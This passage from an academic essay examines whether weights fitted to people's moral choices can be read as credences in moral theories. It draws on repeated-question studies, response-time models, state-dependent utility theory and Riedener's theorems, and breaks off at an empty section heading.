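Hess and Rose suggest using characteristics of the people or the questions to explain differences in noise, or adding a separate measurement to the model. Fiebig and colleagues had tried to explain the differences with limited personal data and several measures of complexity, but had little success. For moral choices, researchers have mostly tried adding a separate measurement, by repeating questions, checking attention and timing answers.

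### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The studies were small, with 19 people in the first analysis and 52 in the second.

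In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

Answers to the easy pairs give an upper limit on how often people answered carelessly. Someone who answers at random will pick her usual answer half the time, so a 1% rate of unusual answers means that at most about 2% of answers were random. If people were no more careless with the controversial pairs, random answers would account for about 1 percentage point of the 12 to 14 points of instability there. Participants also had to confirm each choice and could go back, but they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from something other than slips, unless hard questions make people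 careless.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with eight features per patient, including years of life gained, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to these pairs between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly split.

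Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's other answers to estimate how close the two options in each repeated pair were for that person. Answers were less stable when the options were closer. The softmax rule predicts this pattern whether people are indifferent between close options or badly torn. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person who is indifferent between two patients can alternate between them without her values changing.

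Repeating a question measures how unstable a person's answers are, but it does not separate the inverse temperature from the utility difference. It also holds any omitted consideration fixed. In the example with unrecorded ages, if an analyst treated all the unexplained variation in the second group as fresh noise, she would expect 48% of its members to change their answer when she repeated the question about one extra life. Only 23% would, because the ages are the same the second time. For the question about a broken rule, she would expect 33% and find 25%. The group that ignores age would change 43% of its answers about the extra life, so the second group is more consistent on that question despite its smaller coefficients.

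She could infer from a gap like this that her model was missing something stable, provided that people weren't repeating answers they remembered. She still wouldn't know what was missing, or whether it was a moral consideration or a habit such as favouring the option on the left. If she shuffled the order of the options each time, as both kidney studies did, habits of that kind would count as instability instead.

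### Drift in the fitted models

Both kidney studies also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. But even when simulated answers followed a fixed set of rules without error, the models fitted to them agreed with each other only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between sessions could therefore have come from fitting each model to so few answers, and ordinary response noise would add to that disagreement.

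Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of change, because they found that agreement between a person's models declined as the time between sessions grew. Neither fitting error nor a constant level of noise would produce that decline. The correlation was small, though, at −0.12.

They then divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability. People who gave stable answers to the repeated pairs tended to rely increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Among the 153 people who were unstable in both ways, the importance of different features shifted considerably from session to session. Keswani and colleagues report a strong upward trend in this shift, but they measured it as a running total of squared changes, which cannot fall. A more informative result is that neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher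 for this group than for people who were stable in both ways.

A model's weights can differ from people's own accounts even when their answers are stable. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions to rate how much each feature had influenced them, then compared the ratings with each feature's importance in the fitted models. The ratings and the models differed more for people with stable answers. These people seemed to use few features but reported caring about more, while those with less stable answers both used and reported many. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when Keswani and colleagues compared rankings of the features instead. People may overstate how much they consider. A feature can also matter to someone but have little influence on a fitted model, for instance if she uses it only to break ties.

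### Error or change of mind

A person who answers differently the second time may have made a mistake on either occasion, or may have thought again and reached a better view. A third answer helps to distinguish these. If her answers vary independently around a fixed tendency, she has a 50% chance of switching back, however strong the tendency is, because her first switch is as likely to have been away from her usual answer as towards it. If she has changed her mind for good, she will not switch back. If 30% of those who switched then switched back, the analyst could infer that about 60% of the original switches were noise and 40% were lasting changes, assuming that those who changed for good made no errors afterwards.

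*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used three rounds in this way. It asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could kill one person to save five, and asked again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings switched between "should" and "should not", with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. A study that uses one dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not would therefore classify about one in seven of them differently a week later.

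In the third round, which had 241 participants, the odds of crossing the midpoint were about five times as high for people who had crossed it before as for others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong took this as evidence against reasoned changes of mind, because those ought to last. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of reflectiveness and open-mindedness predicted the changes weakly or not at all.

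The argument from persistence is weaker than it looks. The reported rates and odds imply that very roughly a third of the people who crossed the midpoint crossed back a week later. If the changes were pure noise, half would have crossed back, or slightly less because the scale had a neutral midpoint. So most of the changes were probably noise, but some may have lasted.

Even a lasting change need not be an improvement. Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants who came to rely on fewer features may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, or may have worked out what they cared about by making the choices. Neither averaging all the sessions nor keeping only the last one distinguishes these two cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why people change, and that researchers need to ask participants for their reasons.

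### Attention checks

All three studies included questions to detect inattentive participants. Keswani and colleagues used questions in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney, and they excluded sessions in which participants got such questions wrong. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded 67 of 461 people in the first round alone. The rates of instability above were calculated after these exclusions.

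Checks like these catch people who are hardly reading. They are too easy to catch someone who reads every question but loses concentration when eight features conflict. The exclusions also change the sample, since people who pass every check and return for three sessions are probably more careful than average. The noise measured in such a group may therefore be lower than the noise among respondents to a one-off survey.

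### Response times

People usually take longer over close decisions. The driverless-car data in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* fit this pattern, and *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) found the longest times where its model predicted that people would be indifferent between two ways of sharing. Response time could therefore indicate how strong a preference is, which a single choice does not show.

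The usual tool is the drift diffusion model. A person gathers evidence for two options, with random fluctuations, until the balance reaches a threshold for one of them. *Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation* lists its main parts: the speed at which evidence accumulates (the drift rate), the caution with which the person decides, any initial bias, and the time spent on reading and responding. With no bias, a drift rate of $\mu$, thresholds at $B$ and $-B$, and fluctuations of standard size,

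$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 2\mu B, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{B}{\mu}\tanh(\mu B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the probabilities of the two options. As *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes, the model reduces to the logit formula if the analyst ignores the times. The inverse temperature in a softmax rule therefore partly reflects how cautious people are.

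Suppose two respondents both divert the vehicle 88% of the time, so their log odds are both 2 and we can't distinguish them from their choices alone. Not counting reading time, one takes 4 seconds on average and the other 16. The equations give the first a drift rate of 0.44 and a threshold of 2.3, and the second a drift rate of 0.22 and a threshold of 4.6. The slower respondent finds the difference between the options half as clear but waits for twice as much evidence before choosing.

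However, the equations assume fluctuations of a standard size. If someone's drift rate, threshold and fluctuations were all twice as large, neither her choices nor her response times would change. So a low drift rate may mean that she considers the options nearly equal, or that her thinking about them is noisy. We can use response times to separate caution from the rest of the noise, but not to tell these two explanations apart.

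Response times can still improve estimates of how people trade one thing against another. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tried to recover the average preferences of 98 people from 13,793 anonymous choices between money now and more money later, and adding response times helped. The paper evaluated only the direction of the estimated coefficients, which depends on their ratios, so it did not test whether the method estimated the amount of noise correctly. The choices were also about money, and moral dilemmas take longer to read.

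*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* applied the drift diffusion model to choices between moral foundations such as care and loyalty. Drift rates were lower when a person valued the two foundations about equally, as the theory predicts. But people were also more cautious about negative traits than positive ones, and they needed about 0.2 seconds longer to read descriptions of actions than of traits. Using raw response time to measure indecision would have confused indecision with these differences in caution and reading time.

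The kidney studies don't support the idea that fast answers are careless. When Boerstler and colleagues dropped answers that took less than 3, 6 or 9 seconds, average stability in the second study stayed between 92% and 93%. For the controversial pairs, unusual answers took longer, at 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) likewise found that less consistent people took longer. It suggests that these people may find the task harder in general, or that they may have no settled preference and gain nothing from the extra time.

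Keswani and colleagues also found that people who took longer gave slightly less stable answers. But among the less stable half of participants, those whose fitted models also changed between sessions answered faster than those whose models stayed the same. Discarding fast answers would remove some careless ones, but also many that people would give again. Discarding slow answers would remove the hard cases, which reveal most about how a person weighs lives against rules.

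## Whether a fitted weight can be read as a credence

A fitted weight would not be a credence even if the choices contained no noise. Suppose a respondent always traded three lives against one broken rule, and the analyst knew that she maximized expected choiceworthiness. The analyst still could not tell from her choices how many lives she thinks a broken rule is worth, and so could not infer her credence. Decision theorists met the same obstacle when they tried to infer people's beliefs about ordinary events from their bets.

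### Beliefs and bets

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed that a person's bets reveal her degrees of belief. If she is indifferent between a sure £0.25 and a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.25. Leonard Savage later stated general conditions under which a person chooses as if she had one utility function and one set of probabilities.

The inference goes wrong if the prize matters more in one event than in the other. The main example in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) is a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Robert Aumann put this case to Savage in a letter. Suppose the man thinks the two outcomes equally likely, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He is then indifferent between winning £100 if she lives and £200 if she dies. A bookmaker who assumes that money is worth the same to him whether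 she lives or dies will conclude that he puts her chance of dying at one in three.

Some changes in the value of money would show up in his bets. If his wife's death would make him more cautious, his bets could rank the two outcomes differently at different stakes, which violates one of Savage's conditions. But if her death would halve the value of money to him, his bets would satisfy every condition and the bookmaker would have no warning. Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where a "state" is a way the world might turn out.

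With moral theories in place of states, the derivation in Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, takes one line. Let $p_i$ be a person's credences, all above zero, and let $q_i$ be any other positive credences that add up to 1. Then

$$\sum_i p_i \, CW_i(A) = \sum_i q_i \left[\frac{p_i}{q_i}\, CW_i(A)\right]$$

The right-hand side describes someone with credences $q_i$ whose theories have different units. She gives every option the same score as the first person, so she makes the same choices. The $q_i$ can even be equal, so we can describe anyone who takes four theories seriously as having a credence of 0.25 in each.

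Suppose a respondent has credence 0.25 in the rule-based theory and 0.75 in the other theory, and counts a broken rule as nine lives lost. Multiplying the first credence by three and dividing the rule-based theory's values by three gives a credence of 0.75 and a broken rule that counts as three lives. The two credences now add up to 1.5, so dividing both by 1.5 makes each 0.5.

| | Before | After |
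|---|---|---|
| Credence in utilitarianism | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Credence in the rule-based theory | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Lives that one broken rule is worth | 9 | 3 |
| Score for diverting (five live, one broken rule) | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Score for refraining (one lives, no broken rule) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Every score falls by a third, here and in every other dilemma, so the order of the options never changes.

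Savage avoided the problem by assuming that a prize has the same utility in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that even this convention can be ambiguous. In a version of their example, a euro is worth one dollar if a candidate wins an election and two dollars if she loses. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving a dollar if she wins and a dollar if she loses. If we hold the utility of dollars constant, he appears to think a win and a loss equally likely. If we hold the utility of euros constant, he appears to put the chance of a loss at two thirds. We can't determine from his choices which currency's utility to hold constant.

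Savage's convention isn't available for moral theories. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, points out that moral uncertainty is naturally a problem of state-dependent utility, because theories differ in the value they give the same outcome. Normalization rules take the convention's place, but a person's choices don't show which rule she uses.

The economist Jacques Drèze looked for a solution in cases where people can influence which state occurs. The husband might be able to improve his wife's chances, and we could learn something from how he used that influence under different bets that we couldn't learn from the bets alone. This approach doesn't work for moral theories, because nobody can influence which one is correct.

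Watching a respondent change her mind would not separate her credence from her scaling of the theories either. Suppose an argument halves her odds on the rule-based theory. If she has credence 0.75 and counts a broken rule as one life, her odds fall from 3 to 1.5, so the number of lives she trades against a rule falls from 3 to 1.5. If she instead has credence 0.20 and counts a broken rule as twelve lives, her odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, and the number of lives again falls from 0.25 × 12 = 3 to 0.125 × 12 = 1.5. Her choices would be the same in both cases, before and after the argument.

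### Riedener's theorems

Riedener tries to explain what it would mean for a person to have a credence in a moral theory. He considers only theories about what is good, not theories of duty, and is wary of extending his results to morality in general. He starts from the person's judgments about which option is better in light of her moral uncertainty, rather than from her choices, because she may not care much about morality or may care more about her family.

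His first theorem takes the probabilities of the theories as given. It deals with prospects, each of which specifies how likely every combination of a theory and an outcome is. One prospect might give each of two theories a probability of one half and, whichever is correct, an even chance that an animal suffers or that a person does. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each theory ranks prospects in line with the standard axioms of expected utility. It can compare any two of them, its comparisons are transitive, mixing two prospects with the same third one never reverses their order, and no prospect is infinitely better than another.
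- The person's judgments across theories obey the same axioms.
- If two prospects have the same probabilities for the theories and are equally good on every theory with a positive probability, she judges them equally good. If one is at least as good on all of these theories and better on some, she judges it better.

If all three hold, a single set of utilities represents both the theories' rankings and her judgments, and only the overall zero point and unit are arbitrary. Riedener uses these utilities to define comparisons between theories. Saying that one broken rule is worth nine lives just means that the two count equally in her judgments when the theories are equally probable. Given that definition, her judgments maximize expected choiceworthiness.

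The theorem excludes My Favorite Theory. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another. Two options are equally good according to the first theory, but one is better according to the second. My Favorite Theory follows the first theory and so ranks the options equally, which violates the third condition.

It also excludes caution about moral value. In Riedener's example, two theories are equally probable. One outcome is worth 30 on the first theory and nothing on the second, and the other is worth nothing on the first and 31 on the second. A cautious person might average the square roots of the values instead of the values. The outcomes then score 2.7 and 2.8, but tossing a coin between them scores 3.9, because the toss has an expected value of about 15 on each theory. She therefore prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which violates the axiom about mixing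 prospects.

This first theorem doesn't determine anyone's credences, since the probabilities are part of the prospects. Riedener asks how a theory with a high probability and deflated values differs from one with a low probability and inflated values. He argues that even if we know one theory has three times as much weight as another in someone's judgments, we still need to know whether the weight comes from the probability.

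His later theorem answers by using two sets of judgments across theories. In one set, the prospects still specify how probable each theory is. To give those probabilities a meaning that doesn't presuppose credences, he suggests imagining that God picked the correct theory with a quantum device whose chances we know. In the other set, the prospects say only what happens if each theory is correct, and the person relies on her own credences. A consistency condition links the two sets. If two prospects differ only in what happens under one theory, and she takes that theory seriously, she has to rank them the same way in both. Her judgments then fit the formula

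$$V(a) = \sum_i P(i) \sum_x a(i,x)\, u(i,x)$$

where $a(i,x)$ is the probability that option $a$ leads to outcome $x$ if theory $i$ is correct, $u(i,x)$ is the value of that outcome on that theory, and $P(i)$ is her credence. Only one set of credences fits.

In the running example, the respondent first imagines that the device had an even chance of picking either theory. She compares breaking one rule if the rule-based theory is correct with letting some number of people die if utilitarianism is correct, and finds them equally bad at nine people. So she counts a broken rule as nine lives. When she repeats the comparison without the device, the number is three. Her credence $p$ in the rule-based theory must satisfy $9p = 3(1-p)$, so it is 0.25. The analyst can get the three from ordinary dilemmas but not the nine, because no choice in the study depends on it.

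Riedener works through a longer case, about someone who wonders whether to become a vegan. She is unsure whether animal welfare matters as much as human welfare or half as much. With the theories equally probable, she finds a human death equally bad on both, so human welfare has the same value on each. Relying on her own credences, she finds it as bad to risk two human deaths if the first theory is correct as one if the second is. Her credences are therefore 1/3 and 2/3. She expects a vegan diet to add one unit to animal welfare and take 0.6 from human welfare. The expected change in value is

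$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1 - 0.6) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.5 - 0.6) = \tfrac{1}{15}$$

so she should become a vegan, although the theory she finds more likely says the opposite.

These judgments are strange to ask for. No real act kills a person only if a certain moral theory is correct. In the set with specified probabilities, the theorem also needs comparisons between prospects that give the theories different probabilities, and nobody could face a choice between those. Riedener replies that the prospects are at least conceivable. Brian Hedden has objected that he has few intuitions about such matters and suspects that most people are like him. Riedener is more hopeful, at least about simple cases, and thinks that where people have no intuition there may be no fact of the matter.

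He also describes a theory that does without credences, Weighted Value Maximization. It uses only the judgments without specified probabilities. If these obey the axioms and respect agreement among the theories, each theory has a constant weight in them:

$$W(a) = \sum_i \sum_x a(i,x)\, w(i,x)$$

The theorem does not split $w$ into a credence and a value. Riedener knew of nobody who had defended Weighted Value Maximization, and he prefers expected value where it is available, because credences connect moral judgment to evidence. With credences, if a person gives animals almost no weight, we can ask whether the arguments support so much confidence that animals hardly matter. But Weighted Value Maximization describes what a regression on moral choices can estimate. If the respondents judge in this way and choose accordingly, the coefficients of 0.8 per life and 2.4 per broken rule are these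 weights multiplied by the inverse temperature.

### Cautious choosers

The impossibility of determining both probabilities and utilities from choices depends on people using precise credences to average over theories. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* proves that choices can determine both under many other decision rules, and calls the failure under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

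Mononen illustrates this with health insurance. If a buyer maximizes expected utility, we can't tell from her purchases whether she thinks injury is likely or thinks it is unlikely but dreads it. If instead she has no idea how likely injury is and judges every policy by its worst case, she will buy cover up to the point where she would be equally well off injured or healthy. We can then tell from the policy she picks where the two utilities are equal.

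A less extreme version works for lives and rules. Suppose a respondent can't settle on one credence in the rule-based theory, so she considers everything from 0.4 to 0.6 and judges each option by the credence in that range that makes it look worst. She counts a broken rule as three lives. The worst credence is 0.4 for options that do better on the rule-based theory than on utilitarianism, so among those she trades 2 lives against a rule (0.4 × 3 / 0.6). It is 0.6 for options that do better on utilitarianism, so among those she trades 4.5 lives against a rule (0.6 × 3 / 0.4).

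Her rate of exchange changes where the two theories give an option the same value. If each additional rule kept moves that point by three lives, she counts a rule as three lives, and the analyst can work back from the rates of 2 and 4.5 to the credences of 0.4 and 0.6. No other combination of units and credences would put the change in the same place.

For full identification, Mononen requires the person's uncertainty to be "full-dimensional", which rules out a precise credence or a fixed ratio between any two credences. With two theories, she must have a range of credences. So the method can't confirm that someone's credence is exactly 0.75, because her rate of exchange would then be the same everywhere and there would be no change to find.

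Departing from expected value also isn't enough by itself to separate credence from scale. The person who averages square roots is cautious, but halving her credence in a theory and quadrupling its values doesn't change her choices, because quadrupling the values doubles their square roots.

An analyst who wanted to use the result would have to vary lives and rules independently, over a range wide enough to include options that do better on each theory. The answers would also need so little noise that a change in the rate was visible. Even a visible change might come from a respondent who has no moral doubts and simply cares less about the hundredth life than about the first. The analyst would also need some reason to believe that people are cautious about moral theories in this way. Analysts who fit weighted sums to moral choices assume that they aren't.

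The technical literature is also not fully settled. Baccelli argued in 2019 that rules other than expected utility can reveal beliefs, assuming that utility can vary with the state but not also with the act. Mononen reports that the identification theorems of both Baccelli and Drèze are incorrect as stated, because other probabilities can fit the same choices. Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, separates imprecise beliefs from tastes that vary with the state. In Mononen's description of that model, the best and worst acts each have the same utility in every state. Applying this condition to moral theories would give them all the same range, and so bring back a normalization as an assumption.

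### From belief to action

So far the analyst has known how the respondent turns her beliefs into choices, but in practice the analyst has to assume it. Suppose a respondent has credence 0.7 in the rule-based theory and 0.3 in utilitarianism, and makes no errors. She answers dilemmas in which diverting breaks one rule and saves one to five extra lives, with each number appearing equally often.

| How she decides | Answers that follow the rule |
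|---|---|
| Follows her favourite theory | 100% |
| Follows each theory in proportion to her credence in it | 70% |
| Maximizes expected choiceworthiness, one broken rule worth one life | 40% |
| Maximizes expected choiceworthiness, one broken rule worth two lives | 80% |

A latent class model whose classes follow their theories without error would give the rule-based theory a share of 1 in the first row and 0.7 in the second. The second figure matches her credence, but only because she chooses in a way that few philosophers would recommend. Psychologists have seen similar behaviour, called probability matching, in people trying to predict random sequences.

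A share of 1 would be as compatible with a credence of 0.51 as with certainty. If the respondent follows her favourite theory, a weak argument that moves her from 0.51 to 0.49 will reverse her answer to every dilemma in which the theories conflict, which would look to the analyst like a conversion. A group of seventy people with credence 0.51 in the rule-based theory and thirty with credence 0.51 in utilitarianism would produce a share of 0.7, although their average credence in the rule-based theory is 0.504.

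The proportional chooser changes her answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) when she faces the same conflict twice. An analyst who had fitted a single softmax rule would attribute these changes to response noise, although they come from the credence the analyst wants to measure.

### Doubt and importance

A respondent may also be certain of the moderate theory, which values both lives and rules. Philosophers call this theory pluralist, because it recognizes more than one thing that matters in its own right. If she holds that breaking a rule is as bad as losing three lives, she makes the same choices as the woman who has credence 0.25 in a rule-based theory and counts breaking a rule, on that theory, as equal to losing nine lives. A report that the certain respondent is "75% rule-based" would wrongly present her as uncertain.

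The woman who is certain of the pluralist theory, including its exchange rate, has nothing to learn, so a new argument for utilitarianism will not change her mind. The uncertain woman would want to know which theory is correct before she acted. If diverting saves four lives and breaks one rule, she would give up as many as three of those lives to find out. Wanting to learn therefore distinguishes doubt from pluralism, but it doesn't show how much doubt there is. A woman with credence 0.75 who counts a broken rule as one life would also give up three lives to find out.

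In 2002 the philosopher Michael Smith distinguished three ways in which a moral judgment can vary. Its certitude is how confident the person is, its importance is how much she thinks is at stake, and its robustness is how well her confidence would survive new information and reflection. For example, someone may be sure that a white lie is slightly wrong, but doubt that eating meat is wrong, even though she thinks it is very wrong if it is wrong at all. Certitude corresponds to a credence and importance to the size of the values. A fitted weight combines these two and doesn't reflect robustness.

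Smith used the distinction against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are attitudes more like desires than like beliefs. Desires vary in strength and in how stable that strength is, so the non-cognitivist has only two features with which to explain three features of moral judgments. If strength represents importance, nothing is left to represent certitude, and vice versa.

If Smith is right, non-cognitivists must accept that there is no separate credence for the fitted weight to misrepresent, only the strength of an attitude to measure. Most have instead tried to find room for certitude. James Lenman and Michael Ridge independently proposed that a moral judgment combines a desire-like attitude with an ordinary belief, roughly about what an idealized self or adviser would want or recommend. Certitude is then confidence in that belief. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson argued that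 these accounts fail. One difficulty is that a person can also doubt whether the adviser's approval is the right standard, and confidence about what the adviser would approve does not seem to capture that doubt.

Sepielli's reply uses two attitudes, one inside the other. On an account he takes from Mark Schroeder, to judge an act wrong is to favour blaming people for it. How strongly a person favours the blame can represent her certitude, and how severe the blame is can represent the importance. She could then weakly favour severe blame or strongly favour mild blame. This answers Smith's complaint that there are too few features, but an analyst who sees only her choices may be no better able to tell certitude from importance.

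Nicholas Makins has more recently suggested that ambivalence can serve as moral doubt. Psychologists measure a person's positive and negative attitudes to a thing separately, so they can distinguish someone with strong feelings on both sides from someone with hardly any. On Makins's view, a person who is morally unsure about diverting the vehicle has conflicting attitudes towards it. That makes doubt much more like the conflict a pluralist feels when saving lives would mean breaking a rule, and it would be odd to report the strength of that conflict as the probability that a theory is correct.

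Riedener leaves this dispute aside. He thinks that if a view of moral judgment can't make sense of moral uncertainty, the view is at fault. That seems reasonable for a theory of how people should decide. An analyst who describes what her respondents believe can less easily set the dispute aside, because by using the word "credence" she commits herself to saying that they have beliefs that can be correct or incorrect, or some substitute that behaves the same way.

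### Belief as the best explanation of choice

One can still defend calling a fitted weight a credence. We can't observe beliefs directly, so we attribute them to people to make sense of what they do, and on one view that is all there is to having them. Patrick Maher held that an attribution of probabilities and utilities is correct if it belongs to an interpretation that makes sufficiently good sense of a person's preferences, and better sense than any rival. On this view, if the best account of a respondent's answers gives her a credence of 0.75 in the rule-based theory, then 0.75 is her credence, and it is a mistake to look for a "real" credence behind it.

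Riedener defends a related view, on which a credence is the weight a theory has in someone's considered judgments. He regards the obvious alternative, numbers that people assign to theories by introspection, as rather arbitrary. If someone reports zero confidence in a theory but still takes it seriously whenever it bears on a decision, he would say that she has misjudged her own confidence.

David Christensen objected to Maher that beliefs explain much besides preferences. They can make a person afraid or cause her to perform badly in a competition, so the interpretation that best fits her preferences may fit the rest of her psychology worse than another would. Riedener accepts that there is often no single best interpretation. He favours considered judgments because they respond to new evidence faster than emotions and habits do, and because they are what ought to guide a decision. These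 are good reasons for a philosopher to use considered judgments, but they give less support to an analyst whose data are quick answers to thousands of dilemmas.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has beliefs but is indifferent between all things, so that no preference could reveal what he believes. Riedener replies that he defines credences for people who make the relevant judgments, and that his definition need not cover a person who makes none. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg objected that real people rarely satisfy the axioms and so don't have credences in the technical sense. Riedener answers that he is describing how people should judge, and that the general idea can allow for some incoherence, for instance by giving a person a range of credences. Neither reply is much help to an analyst who wants to describe respondents as they are.

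The larger obstacle for fitted weights is that an interpretation passes Maher's test only if it is better than its rivals. A credence of 0.75 in the rule-based theory, with a broken rule worth one life, fits the choices exactly as well as a credence of 0.25 with a broken rule worth nine lives, and as well as certainty in the pluralist theory. If simplicity breaks the tie at all, it may well favour the pluralist interpretation, which needs only one theory and an exchange rate. Riedener appeals to simplicity when he compares theories that share a value: a person who comes to think that beauty matters as well as pleasure has no reason to change her mind about what pleasure is worth. That reasoning does not carry over to pure utilitarianism and the pure rule-based theory, because they share no value.

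Baccelli concluded in 2015 that a full solution to the problem of state-dependent utility has to use preferences that go beyond choices. For moral theories, these would include preferences about what to do if a given theory had a stated chance of being correct. If respondents could express such preferences consistently, the analyst would have the missing comparison of value and could use it to derive a defensible credence. The usual dilemmas about vehicles and kidneys don't elicit these preferences.

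## Measuring credence separately from choice

In the running example, a respondent's choices give one equation, $pk/(1-p) = 3$, with two unknowns. Here $p$ is her credence in the rule-based theory, and $k$ is the number of lives that one broken rule is worth before she takes her credences into account. Finding $p$ requires a second equation, and the obvious way to get one is to ask her about the theories themselves.

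### Confidence in a theory

An analyst can ask each respondent how likely she thinks each theory is to be correct. If a respondent says 60% for the rule-based theory and 40% for utilitarianism, her $k$ is 3 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 2. Rounding has little effect here, since credences in the rule-based theory between 0.55 and 0.65 give a $k$ between 2.5 and 1.6. It has a large effect when she thinks a theory is unlikely. A credence of 5% in the rule-based theory gives a $k$ of 57, a credence of 1% gives a $k$ of 297, and few people could say which of the two credences they have.

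The list of theories also has to be complete. Suppose a respondent has credence 0.5 in utilitarianism, 0.2 in the pure rule-based theory and 0.3 in the moderate theory, with a broken rule as bad as four lost lives. Her rate of exchange is then

$$\frac{0.2\,k + 0.3 \times 4}{0.5 + 0.3} = 3$$

so $k$ is 6. If the questionnaire offered only the two pure theories and she kept their proportions, she would report 29% and 71%, and the analyst would calculate a $k$ of 7.5.

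A weather forecaster can learn how often it rains when she gives a 60% chance, and an employer can pay her for accuracy. Neither is possible for confidence in moral theories, so two people who are equally confident in a theory may report different numbers, such as 60% and 80%.

Riedener thinks introspected numbers are arbitrary and liable to differ from a person's considered judgments, so it would be reckless to rest the most important decisions in life on them alone. He does let people start from them. If a person's numbers imply verdicts she finds highly implausible, for instance by giving average utilitarianism far too much influence, he thinks she should adjust them until they fit judgments she can accept.

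This is a good reason not to equate the stated number with the credence, but a weaker reason not to collect it. Purely arbitrary numbers would change if the analyst asked again a week later and would be unrelated to anything else the respondent said, and the analyst can check for both. Riedener's own method also relies on introspection, since a person has to come up with a number when judging how many deaths would be as bad as a broken rule. His advice to revise creates a problem for measurement, because once a respondent has adjusted her stated confidence to fit her judgments, it is no longer independent evidence about the beliefs behind them. The analyst should therefore record her first answer before inviting her to change it.

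### How much is at stake

The analyst can ask for $k$ instead of $p$. She might ask respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how wrong it would be to divert the vehicle if the rule-based theory were correct, and how wrong it would be to refrain if utilitarianism were correct. This method assumes that a rating of 80 means the same on both theories. If a respondent reserves 100 for the worst act on each theory, she has given the theories equal ranges, and her ratings do not show how she compares them when she chooses.

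Small errors in such ratings can also reverse a recommendation. In *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, the psychologist Maximilian Theisen (2024) gives the example of a gynaecologist who is 70% certain that a twelve-week fetus lacks moral status. Theisen scores performing an abortion as −100 if the fetus has moral status and refusing one as −40 if it does not, with 0 for the other two combinations. The expected values are −30 for performing it and −28 for refusing, so the gynaecologist should refuse. If refusing scored −50, or if the gynaecologist were 72% certain, he should perform it. Theisen notes that he chose the scores arbitrarily, and respondents supplying their own would probably not do much better.

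The analyst can avoid the rating scale by asking the respondent to compare two mistakes directly. One is breaking one rule when the rule-based theory is correct, and the other is letting some number of people die when utilitarianism is correct. The respondent says how many deaths would make the two mistakes equally grave. If she says nine, her credence in the rule-based theory is 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25.

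The respondent may well ignore the supposition and give the number of lives that she thinks justifies breaking a rule, all things considered. That number is 3, so the formula gives a credence of 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5. Any respondent who does this will get 0.5, whatever her rate of exchange. If the credences in a study cluster around one half, the reason may therefore be only that people misunderstood the question.

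### Prospects that depend on the correct theory

Riedener's hypothetical prospects, in which a random device with known chances picks the correct theory, make the supposition harder to ignore. The respondent compares breaking one rule if the rule-based theory is correct with killing $n$ people if utilitarianism is correct. If the rule-based theory has a stated chance of $r$, she should find the two equally bad when

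$$n = k\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

For a respondent with a $k$ of 9, $n$ should be 3 when the stated chance is one quarter, 9 when it is one half and 27 when it is three quarters. Asking at several stated chances lets the analyst check whether the respondent is using them.

Riedener assumes that she adopts the stated chances as her own degrees of belief, but a real respondent might move only part of the way towards them. Suppose her own credence is 0.25 and she always settles halfway between that and the stated chance. When told that the chance is one half, she reasons as if it were 0.375 and answers 5.4 instead of 9, and the analyst would infer a credence of 0.36. Her answers at the three chances would be 3, 5.4 and 9. They grow by less than a factor of three at each step, so the analyst can see that something is wrong.

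The analyst also needs to check that the respondent understands each theory as intended. Riedener does this with a choice between the certain death of a bear and some probability of a human death. If a theory treats the two as equally bad when the probability is one half, it counts the bear's welfare half as much as the human's. For the rule-based theory, the analyst could ask the respondent to compare breaking one rule for certain with a chance of breaking three. If she thinks the theory treats these as equally bad when the chance is one third, she understands it as counting every broken rule equally.

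### Changing the evidence for a theory

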